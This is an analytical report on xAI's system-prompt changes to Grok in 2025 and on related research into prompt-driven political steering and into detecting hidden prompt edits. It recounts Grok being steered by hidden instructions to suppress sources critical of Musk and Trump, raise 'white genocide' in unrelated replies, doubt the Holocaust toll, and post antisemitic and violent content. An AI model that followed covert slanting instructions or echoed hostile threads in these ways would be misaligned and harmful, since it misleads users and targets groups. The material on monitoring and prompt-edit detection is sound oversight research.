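The wording works largely by association, because the model learned in training which phrases and opinions tend to occur together. People who say they are about to be politically incorrect usually go on to express a fairly recognizable set of views about immigration, crime, sex and race. Putting the phrase in the prompt makes the model more likely to express that whole set of views, although xAI has named none of them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely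 understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Mahadevan compared the instruction to a dial, telling Czopek that if you turn it up, "you're going to get a flood of politically incorrect posts".

The media line probably works differently, by changing what the model treats as evidence. Most people and most web pages get crime figures and economic studies through journalists. If the model discounts journalists' conclusions, it has to rely on other sources, such as think tanks, posts on X or what it learned in training. That can change answers that have nothing to do with political correctness, such as one about inflation.

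In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. Some of their prompts included a general instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the model had no assigned political role, this instruction raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-option scale, with the claim that one-party states are efficient by 1.22 steps, and with a statement about astrology by 1.20.

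Although nobody had asked the models to believe in horoscopes, the instruction seems to have made them more willing to agree with whatever statement they were given, and some of those statements were authoritarian or racist. Debevc and colleagues picked these three statements because the answers to them changed most, so they are not typical of the test. But a developer who checked only the answers it had meant to change would miss side effects like these.

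### Why the answers moved unevenly

Part of the explanation is presumably that "politically incorrect" has a clearer meaning on some subjects than on others. There is no obvious politically incorrect position on interest rates, for example. But this can't be the main reason for what the Times found, because the phrase has a clear meaning on abortion and discrimination, and Grok's answers on those subjects mostly moved left.

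xAI's lines may also have been less right-wing than they sounded. Refusing to defer to authority is as much a libertarian attitude as a conservative one, and libertarians lean right on taxes and regulation but left on abortion. That fits the Times's pattern fairly well, but it doesn't explain the answers on discrimination, since many libertarians oppose government remedies for it. The requirement that claims be well substantiated may have mattered more on that topic, because a large body of research documents discrimination. These are guesses, and testing them would require adding one line at a time to an otherwise unchanged prompt.

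Experiments on other models show that some opinions are harder to shift than others. Debevc and colleagues also assigned the models political roles and counted how many answers pointed in the requested direction, with 50% expected by chance. When the role was an authoritarian left-winger, 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian. These averages leave out the smallest model, which answered at random. The models almost never refused. One rejected "an eye for an eye" in favor of rehabilitation, a left-wing but not authoritarian answer.

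When the role was an authoritarian right-winger, 81% of the largest Gemma model's social answers went the requested way. The model could evidently give authoritarian answers, but it didn't combine them with being on the left, so the explanation does not seem to be that social opinions are more fixed than economic ones. Perhaps that combination is rare in its training text, or the test's definition of an authoritarian left doesn't match what the model has learned. Debevc and colleagues could not tell which.

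Their results for a centrist role bear more directly on xAI's stated aim of neutrality. When the largest Gemma model was given this role, its share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell from 61% to 21% on economic questions and from 57% to 26% on social ones. But the direction of its answers hardly changed. On social questions, 70% pointed in the libertarian direction without a role, and 71% did with the centrist role. A company that asks for neutrality and gets milder answers could therefore easily think that the lean has gone.

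Models also differ in how much such instructions change their answers. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, used system prompts to tell models to answer as left-wing or right-wing political advisers. Most models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, changed few of their yes-or-no answers, and spelling out positions on nine topics made little difference. The smaller GPT-5 models changed much more. Putting four political questions with sample answers into the user's message worked better, moving economic answers in particular among the larger and newer models. Reversing the sense of the test questions produced unexpected shifts in most models, so some of the apparent movement may have come from how the questions were phrased.

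Bianchi and colleagues didn't test Grok, but *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) included a small version, Grok-3-mini. The study asked nine models about 24 political issues using five prompting techniques, and Grok-3-mini's positions were the most persistent. This makes it harder to attribute the Times's findings to Grok agreeing to anything. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control", pointing out that it criticizes Musk and his positions every day.

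### A recreated prompt and the live bot

The Times recreated xAI's prompts, but the live bot on X also reads the thread in which someone has tagged it and may search for recent posts. On June 17, the live bot answered the violence question by saying that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly, whereas Grok with the recreated May 16 prompt declined to answer. If that prompt was still in use in June, Grok gave two quite different responses under the same instructions. The wording of the question, the thread or the search results could each explain the difference.

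xAI also changed the model, releasing Grok 4 between the July 8 and July 11 edits, and the same instruction may affect two models differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives some idea of how large such differences can be. It tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same scripted conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and to the first follow-up pressing it for an answer. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and the positions it took also differed. The study could not establish whether xAI had intended any of this.

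The small number of questions also limits what the results can show. Assuming exactly 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten if each answer were equally likely to move either way. The overall count is therefore weak evidence of a general push to the right. The division by subject and the reversal after July 8 are more convincing because neither depends on the total alone. But the 41 questions cover the economy, government and social issues, so there are few on each subject, and a couple of oddly worded questions on abortion could change the result for social issues.

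The wording of test questions can affect the stance a model appears to take. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared questions built from fixed templates with questions written by a language model. When the questions favored one side, the two methods gave stances for Grok 4.3 that differed by an average of 0.46 scale points, and not in a consistent direction. The Times reduced this problem by asking the same questions on each date, so its comparisons between prompts are more reliable than any statement about where Grok stands politically.

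The published prompts may be incomplete. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated its repository by hand, and that one of the lines the company blamed for the antisemitic posts had never appeared there. A reconstruction based on the repository would miss such a line.

Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test that outsiders can use to look for unannounced edits. They ask a model the same questions several times on two occasions, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the averages of the two batches are. Then they shuffle the answers between the batches many times and measure again each time. If the shuffled batches are almost never as different as the real ones, the model or its instructions have probably changed.

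They tried this on Grok 4 with five open-ended questions, using xAI's prompt and a version they had rewritten to favor conservative Christian values. The test was right in all 50 comparisons, 37 with different prompts and 13 with identical ones. It is almost too sensitive, since even spelling mistakes in a prompt can trigger it. It also doesn't show which way the answers moved, so someone would still have to read them to find out whether xAI had changed Grok's politics or made a minor edit.

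## Instructions on a single topic: February and May 2025

Instead of giving a chatbot a general attitude, a developer can write an instruction about one subject. This looks safer because the developer chooses which answers to change. In the first half of 2025, xAI disowned two such instructions to Grok. One shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, and the other made the @grok bot bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball.

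### Sources on Musk and Trump

Days after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, users posted screenshots of it saying that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who led engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added a line to the prompt as a quick fix to keep Grok from commenting on death penalty cases.

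Grok 3 also tended to name Musk when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X. By February 23, users had noticed a new line in its search instructions: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* recounts that users learned of the line from Grok's own responses.

Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results saying* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Babuschkin, the employee thought the line would help and added it without asking anyone. He wrote that Musk "was not involved at any point".

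VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. According to The Decoder, Babuschkin apparently replied that a review had taken place but had missed the line before a larger update went out. This explanation is not much more reassuring, because the line named the company's owner.

Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the system working, because xAI kept its prompts open. But xAI had not yet started publishing them, so users depended on Grok to repeat the text, and the same prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said the instruction was only meant to stop the text from appearing in answers by accident.

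The February instruction probably had a limited effect, because it applied only to what Grok found by searching, not to what the model had learned in training. Around the time of the reversal, Fortune asked Grok the questions that users had been asking, and it replied, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation." The instruction was also hard to notice, because it made no difference unless a search returned a forbidden source. Someone asking about the weather would never have noticed it, and even someone asking about misinformation would have seen only an answer with a few sources missing.

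### The replies of May 14

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the @grok bot. For hours, the bot answered unrelated questions by talking about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa.

A baseball podcast's account asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, who plays for the Baltimore Orioles. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* quotes the reply, in which Grok gave a figure for his season and then moved on to "the South African context". It discussed attacks on farms and "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song whose title uses a word for a white farmer. Another user, who wanted to confirm the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary, got a similar reply, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized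 modification'* reports that Grok also brought up South Africa in response to questions about a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Grok left similar remarks under a selfie of someone's new haircut.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo she had taken at a dog show and the question "is this true?" Grok began its answer with "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". When some users pointed out that its replies were off topic, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject of South Africa.

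The replies stopped within a few hours. Many were deleted, so nobody outside the company can count how many people received one. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. During that time, OpenAI's Sam Altman posted that he was sure xAI would soon provide "a full and transparent explanation", then mocked Grok's replies by bringing up white genocide himself.

Late on Thursday, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said the change violated its "internal policies and core values" and circumvented its review process. xAI did not name the person responsible or the topic, and it never released the wording of the change.

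Many people suspected Musk, who grew up in South Africa and has often accused its government of being anti-white. That week, the Trump administration had brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* adds that on May 13 Musk had shared a video of roadside crosses that supposedly each stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok about it, Grok corrected him, saying the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. The bot's odd replies began the next day. The timing is suggestive, but Gizmodo concedes that it isn't proof. An employee who had seen Grok correct Musk in public could have had the same idea.

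### The evidence on the claim itself

The 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide as acts committed with the intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Nobody disputes that white farmers have been murdered in South Africa, but showing that a genocide is under way there would require evidence that the killings are part of an effort to destroy white South Africans as a group.

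That evidence is missing. Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* describes the theory as widely debunked and notes that South Africa has one of the world's highest murder rates, which affects all groups. The country's government says there is no evidence of persecution and calls the talk of genocide unfounded, according to Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*. A government accused of a crime would deny it in any case, so the murder rate is the better argument. If killings are common in every group, one would expect some victims to be white even without a plot.

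AfriForum, a group that campaigns for Afrikaners, says farm murders are racially motivated. Some of them may be, but that would not make them a genocide. Critics, including Musk, also call South Africa's land expropriation policy racist against whites. People can reasonably argue about that policy, but even if it is racist, that would not show that anyone is exterminating white farmers.

### Grok's account of its own instructions

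The edit had a strong effect on which subject Grok raised but a much weaker one on what it concluded. If someone wanted Grok to promote the claim, the attempt went badly. Grok usually called the claim "debated" or "controversial", which gave it too much credit but did not endorse it. In the reply about Henderson, Grok wrote that official data put farm murders down to "broader crime, not systemic targeting", and that South African courts treat the song as protected speech.

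Grok's own replies suggested an explanation for this mixture. When a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation, Grok wrote a noncommittal paragraph about him, then added, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", and began the next sentence with "Yet" (Thompson, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*). Elsewhere it recited what it presented as the instruction, including a clause saying that its replies should reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". If the recitation was accurate, the order to treat the claim as true probably conflicted with what the model had learned from its training text, and it hedged as a compromise.

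But a model's report of its own prompt is weak evidence. The prompt is part of Grok's input, so Grok can copy from it, as it did correctly in February. Grok can also produce a plausible prompt that nobody wrote, because it works by predicting plausible text. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the answer alone.

The way people questioned Grok made its explanations even less reliable. CNBC, asking from several accounts, got Grok to say that it "was instructed to address the topic", according to CNBC Africa. One question, whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss white genocide "specifically", was leading. Grok also reads the thread around a question, and by then the threads were full of people speculating about Musk. One reply named him as "the likely source of this instruction", The Daily Beast reported. Grok has no access to records of who edits its prompt, so it could only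 guess.

By Thursday morning, Grok's replies denied that anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject. Later replies attributed the behavior to an "unauthorized modification", the phrase in xAI's statement. Both answers are what one would expect from a model that no longer had the instruction in its prompt, retained nothing from the day before, and could retrieve news reports.

Exact repetition would be better evidence, because if Grok gives the same unusual sentence to different users who ask in different ways, it is more likely to be copying the sentence than inventing it. In May, the strongest confirmation that someone had edited the prompt came from xAI, which confirmed only that a political instruction existed.

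### Why one subject turned up everywhere

The system prompt is included in every conversation, so a line about South Africa is there even when someone asks about a haircut. The model has learned in training that developers put things in the prompt because they want them to affect the answer. Unless the line says when it applies, the model has to infer this, and could reasonably conclude that it always applies.

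An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a town runs a chatbot for its residents, and that a false rumor about the tap water is going around. An official adds a line to the prompt:

> You are the town's assistant. Keep your answers short. Accept that the tap water is safe. Cite the March inspection.

A resident asks when the library closes. The model may well reply that it closes at six and that, regarding tap water, the March inspection found no problems. Nothing in the prompt marks the water as relevant only to some questions, and "cite" is an order to say something. A better version would be:

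> You are the town's assistant. Keep your answers short. If a resident asks whether the tap water is safe, say that the March inspection found no problems. Otherwise, this instruction does not apply.

The question about the library should now get an answer about the library. The model still reads the line each time, but the line includes a condition that the question doesn't meet. Some cases remain unclear, such as a question about the water in the public pool, and a model can still misjudge them.

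xAI knows how to write such conditions. The Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett reproduce tells the model to explain its working "for closed-ended mathematics questions", and people who ask about baseball see no trace of it.

The dog photo fits this explanation especially well. The user asked Grok "Is this true?", but a picture of a dog contains no claim. If the prompt contained a disputed claim about South Africa, that was the only claim Grok could check.

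Golbeck reached a similar conclusion from the replies alone. She told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2025) that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake, so it came up far more often than intended. She reasoned that a chatbot's answers normally vary, but these replies kept making nearly identical points. "Hard-coded" is a little too strong, since the wording did vary and Grok often answered the user's question first, which looks more like a model following an instruction than a program pasting in fixed text.

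Two other explanations deserve some consideration. If the clause Grok recited about unrelated queries was real, whoever edited the prompt may have meant the subject to come up everywhere. This seems unlikely, because someone trying to persuade the public would probably not start with replies to unrelated posts such as pictures of dogs. Someone could also have changed the model's internals. In 2024 Anthropic adjusted values inside its chatbot Claude to make a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge without being instructed to. But xAI says the edit was to the prompt, and the problem appeared and disappeared within a day, which is consistent with a prompt edit.

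The missing condition also exposed the edit. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, only people who asked about the country would have seen the result, and many of them would have taken it for Grok's ordinary opinion.

### The Holocaust replies

On May 15, the day after the South Africa replies, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream" sources and said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because people could manipulate numbers for political ends.

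The Holocaust is one of the best-documented crimes in history, and the primary evidence Grok had asked for exists. No single document lists every victim, but the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum bases the death toll on Nazi Germany's documents and on population data from before and after the war. The overwhelming majority of historians accept that figure, as NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025) explains.

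Reports differ on how xAI explained this. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* says that the company attributed the reply to the unauthorized change of May 14, and NZCity reports that xAI called it a "programming error, not intentional denial". But on May 19, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the reply and the change were connected. Part of the confusion may come from the bot, which posts from a company account and explains its own behavior when asked, so its replies are easy to mistake for statements by xAI.

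The Decoder thought the rogue edit might be connected to the Holocaust reply. In one of its recitations, Grok had said the temporary prompt included an instruction to be skeptical of "mainstream narratives", and the model could have applied this to the Holocaust without anyone intending it. But Grok's recitations are weak evidence. The timing is also a problem, because the South Africa replies had stopped on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. If xAI had already restored the old prompt by then, the rogue edit could not have caused the Holocaust reply.

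The ordinary prompt is at least as likely a cause. The reply about the Holocaust sounds very much like the prompt's lines on extreme skepticism and on not deferring to mainstream authority. But those lines can't be the whole explanation, because by May 21 Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream scholarship, and the lines were still in the prompt four days later. They may have made such a reply more likely but still uncommon, so that it took a particular question, or chance, to produce one.

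### Published prompts, review and monitoring

xAI promised three remedies in its statement of May 15. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their leading systems. xAI's collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot and a feature that explains posts on X. It also included text that xAI inserts into some API requests, whereas Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to its API.

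Readers have to trust that the public copy of Grok's prompts matches what xAI is running. In July 2025, Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* called xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand "clearly not adequate for the job" and recommended that it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI doesn't seem to have taken the advice. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, showed the last change as six months old. xAI had released Grok 4.3 in April, so either the new model was running on old prompts or, more likely, the public copy was out of date. Researchers also found unseen instructions in some API requests in 2026.

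The company has also promised less since then. In the safety framework it updated in December 2025, xAI (2025) lists kinds of information that it "may publish", such as benchmark results and staff surveys. The list does not include system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI a D for information sharing in July 2026, but that grade covers ten indicators and is weak evidence about prompts in particular.

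Even a complete and current prompt would not show everything that shapes Grok's answers. In April 2025, The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now said that this was hard to determine, and rephrasing the question didn't help. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected some other intervention, such as further training. New search results could also have softened the answers, but it is not obvious that they would have affected both models in the same way. When somebody asked for openness about methods such as further training, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". Andrew Berry of the University of Technology Sydney welcomed the published prompts but told Australia's ABC that companies should also describe which training data they filter out and which sources they trust most.

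Soon after xAI introduced its new review process, one of its engineers accepted an edit saying that Grok should "always regard claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true". A stranger had proposed it on GitHub, where anyone can suggest changes to published files. xAI reversed the change before it could reach X, but the stranger pointed out that a rogue employee would have an even easier time. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because the public files are a copy and accepting an edit there may not have changed the live prompt, but the reviewer still approved a claim that everyone at xAI should have recognized that week.

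Review can stop an employee who acts alone, as xAI said happened in both incidents, but it does little to stop an instruction that the head of the company wants. Musk later wrote that he had worked on the system prompt himself.

In its framework, xAI presents Grok's public replies on X as an advantage because the company can watch them for problems and respond rapidly. Strangers did notice the May replies almost at once, which would have taken longer in private chats. But a monitoring team begins work only after Grok has posted, and the antisemitic replies of July 8 came less than two months after xAI promised such a team. Monitors also look for replies that stand out, so they would have no reason to notice a slanted answer to a relevant question, such as the February instruction would have produced.

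### Detecting an edit from the answers

Before xAI admitted anything, the investor Paul Graham wrote that Grok's behavior looked like a bug from a recent patch, Newsday reported. He was right, but the change was easy to spot in Grok's answers. Kröger and Barkett wanted to detect much less obvious edits with the test described earlier, which compares two batches of a model's answers to the same questions.

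One of their experiments resembles a single-topic instruction. They added a sentence to a bland prompt that cast the model as a believer in one conspiracy theory or political controversy, such as Pizzagate, the false story of a child-trafficking ring at a Washington pizza restaurant. It told the model to let this belief influence its answers without stating it. They then asked about economic inequality, national identity, education, public safety and social change, but never mentioned the theory.

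The test flagged all 62 pairs of batches with different prompts for both GPT-4o and its smaller version, and 61 of 62 for Claude Sonnet 4. It wrongly flagged at most one of the 38 pairs with identical prompts for each model. An instruction about one subject had therefore measurably changed answers about others, even though it included a direction to be discreet. The topic may not explain the whole change, because many of the added sentences also gave the model a personality, such as "a trusted member of a close-knit community", which alone could change how it talks about schools.

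An example in the paper shows why a statistical test is useful. When a model was asked about abortion under a neutral prompt, it listed points of agreement and dispute. When the prompt told it to act as a discreet member of a conservative Christian community, it recommended adoption and support for families, and spoke of making abortion rarer "through love, support, and genuine care", but never mentioned religion. Someone who saw only the second answer might find it thoughtful and have no reason to suspect an instruction.

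The test scored perfectly on Grok 4, but every correct detection involved the same heavy-handed rewrite of xAI's prompt, in which Kröger and Barkett told the model, among other things, to check media reports against "biblical values". The result doesn't show that the test would catch a single line added to a prompt of that length.

An outsider monitoring Grok this way would need to have collected answers before the edit. Run daily at the 5% threshold that Kröger and Barkett used, the test would also be expected to produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. The live @grok bot's search results change from day to day too, so the effects of a busy news week could be mistaken for those of a new prompt.

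The choice of questions matters most for instructions on a single topic. If an instruction applies only when a user asks about South Africa, and the model follows that condition, its answers about schools and inequality will stay the same. An auditor would have to think to ask about South Africa to find the instruction.

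## The antisemitic posts of July 2025

For much of July 8, 2025, the @grok bot praised Adolf Hitler and insulted Jews on X. xAI blamed a fault in the software around the model, which would make the posts largely an accident. Many news reports pointed instead to the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims that xAI had added two days earlier. If so, the posts came from the attempt to make Grok less "woke".

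### July 4 to July 12

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The next day, Grok told a user that noticing "forced diversity" and "anti-white stereotypes" could ruin films, Fast Company (2025) reported. Someone then asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and inserted such themes. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* quotes the reply, which began with "Yes" and named Jewish executives. The Forward's *Calling itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* dates Grok's remarks about Jewish executives to July 6. eWeek reported that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic.

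xAI dates the fault to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, when it updated some code that the bot relied on. By Tuesday morning it had noticed bad replies and begun to investigate.

Tuesday's best-known exchange started with an X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, which Czopek describes as a troll account. Flash floods in Texas had just killed children at a Christian summer camp, and the account called the children "future fascists". Grok told users that a woman in a screenshot was Steinberg and added, "and that surname? Every damn time", which alludes to an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. Grok had misidentified the woman. NPR found what appears to be the source video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods.

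When users asked about the surname, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, drew attention to the replies. A user commenting on his post asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", and Grok chose Hitler. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

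Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after the version of Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D, and later posted that this was "pure satire". The name kept appearing after the incident because Grok 4 found the joke through a search. According to JNS's *Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*, Grok posted antisemitic rhymes when shown a photo of eight Jewish men, including a conservative commentator and a Democratic congressman. It also wrote a detailed rape fantasy about Will Stancil, a liberal commentator. Some users pointed out that Grok had misidentified the woman in the screenshot. CBS News reported that Grok admitted the error several times and then returned to antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

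At around 3 p.m. Pacific time, Grok called its praise of Hitler "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". About an hour later, a statement on its account said that xAI was removing the posts and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The bot stopped answering in text and posted only images for a while, then stopped posting those too. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could still use Grok privately.

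On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced that she was leaving, without saying whether the posts were a reason. xAI released Grok 4 that night. Late on Friday, July 11, California time, xAI apologized for the bot's "horrific behavior" and switched its public replies back on.

### Turkey, Poland and other responses

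On July 9, a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that the authorities had identified about 50 of them, which they said insulted President Erdogan, religious values and Mustafa Kemal Ataturk, the founder of modern Turkey. The chief prosecutor opened an investigation. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison under Turkish law.

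This restriction covered only particular posts, although news outlets often called it a ban on Grok. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found that people in Turkey could still use the chatbot days later. A minister said that the government would block Grok completely if it had to. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported that a Turkish court ordered a block on the bot's whole X account in September, citing national security and public order. When Nazli wrote, the authorities had not yet applied that order and the account was still accessible.

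Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, after Grok made offensive comments about Polish politicians. DNA Magazine's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Loves Hitler And Offers Advice On Gay R*P*, a report on the fantasies about Stancil, mentions that the posts also led to at least one threat of a lawsuit. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, called the bot's output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". It had defended Musk earlier that year, when many other Jewish organizations would not.

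### What xAI said had gone wrong

xAI explained the failure in the same thread as its apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. It said that an update to "an upstream code path" had brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that it had withdrawn from use. "Upstream" here means that the code ran before the model did, presumably while putting together the text that the model would read. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI said that the language model itself was not at fault.

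To find the lines responsible, its engineers ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time to see what changes. They blamed three instructions:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already said.

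According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to engage the user, and made it reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* adds that the revived text included an instruction to be "maximally based", but xAI did not list this phrase among the lines it blamed.

The timing supports this account, since sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, about when Grok disowned its praise of Hitler. But the explanation was convenient for xAI, because a coding mistake looks less bad than a deliberate change that Musk had just advertised. The thread, as Engadget quotes it, includes no results from the ablations, and outsiders could not repeat the ablations from the published prompts because at least one of the three lines had never appeared there.

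### Which instructions were to blame

The timing of the posts suggests that the "politically incorrect" line of July 6 did not cause them by itself. The remark about "forced diversity" came the day before that edit. The answer about Jewish executives may well have come after it, but the worst posts did not appear until July 8. xAI then put a version of the line back within about three days, and Grok 4 launched with it in its prompt, without a second outbreak like that of July 8.

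This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the line returned with more restrictions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the repaired prompt required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" and told Grok not to engage with users who seemed to be provoking it. xAI also said it now blocked hate speech before Grok posted. But even the original line allowed only "well substantiated" claims, and nothing substantiates Grok's remarks about Jewish surnames. The line may have made Grok more likely to make such remarks, but it doesn't seem to have been enough to cause the posts.

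The revived instructions fit Tuesday's events much better. If they were the cause, the trouble should have started suddenly on Monday night, ended suddenly on Tuesday afternoon and affected only the public bot. The most notorious posts do fall within that period. On Wednesday morning, The Forward asked Grok the same question that had led it to name Hitler. Grok suggested Nelson Mandela, followed by Martin Luther King Jr. and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel. Grok 4 was not yet out, so this was probably the same model without the revived instructions.

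That answer also counts against a theory from Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her suggestion that xAI had quietly started using Grok 4 before its official launch. Her theory would explain the odd replies before Monday night. But she also thought a real fix would probably require retraining, and Grok appears to have recovered within a day.

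xAI's explanation has trouble with the weekend, though. The answer about Jewish executives came before the faulty update, and according to the Daily Dot, users later found strange replies going back to July 5. Something had already made Grok more receptive to this material, even if it was only a run of leading questions.

The revived instructions, which told Grok to match the thread and not to worry about causing offense, were old. Grok had presumably worked under them before without calling itself MechaHitler. One plausible reason for the difference is that on July 8 they were combined with newer lines that told Grok to distrust the media and allowed politically incorrect claims. Together, the two sets may have made Grok more likely to repeat a hostile thread and less likely to check the thread's claims.

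### Goading and imitation

Musk first said that users had manipulated Grok, and many certainly tried. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users prompted the rape narratives. The question about Hollywood was a leading one. In 2016, users did much the same to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, and got it to praise Hitler within 24 hours.

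In most of its toxic replies from March to October 2025, Grok was either playing a character at the user's request or copying the user's abusive tone. Migliarini and colleagues screened its replies from this period with software that detects toxic language, and three people reviewed the 366 it flagged, about 0.09% of the total. Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. For instance, one user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which swore back while correctly explaining that heat affects the proteins in muscle.

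This study is better evidence of Grok's usual behavior than of what it posted on July 8. The software flagged no "identity attacks" in the seven months, which can't be right if the data include the July 8 posts. The data may not include them, because xAI had deleted many of them and the researchers collected fewer conversations in July. The software might also miss a phrase like "every damn time", which contains no slur.

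Engadget objects to the goading theory on the grounds that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. "Unprompted" must mean that the user hadn't asked for anything antisemitic, since Grok normally replies only when a user tags it. The remark about the surname Steinberg seems to be an example, because the reports don't describe anyone asking Grok what kind of name it was. Goading also doesn't explain the timing. People had been trying to provoke Grok for as long as it had been on X, yet in June it was still calling the trope about Jewish control antisemitic.

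Imitation of the posts Grok was reading better explains the surname remark. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), citing Rolling Stone, says that Grok apparently absorbed the antisemitic abuse directed at the Steinberg account. If so, even an innocent question could get an antisemitic answer, because the antisemitism came from other people in the thread. According to CBS News, some users noted that Grok seemed to be taking its information from far-right troll accounts, which would also explain why it misidentified the woman. Imitation would also explain why Grok relapsed after admitting the mistake, since it could still read the abusive posts.

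Grok had always read the threads it replied in, however, so imitation alone does not explain why its posts became so much worse on July 8. The change is explained by one of the revived instructions, which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post. Imitation and xAI's explanation are therefore mostly the same, since the instruction caused Grok to take its words from the thread. xAI seems to have taken the problem seriously, because its repaired prompt told Grok to assume that subjective views from X users were biased, where the earlier version had mentioned only the media.

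### Extremist text in pretraining

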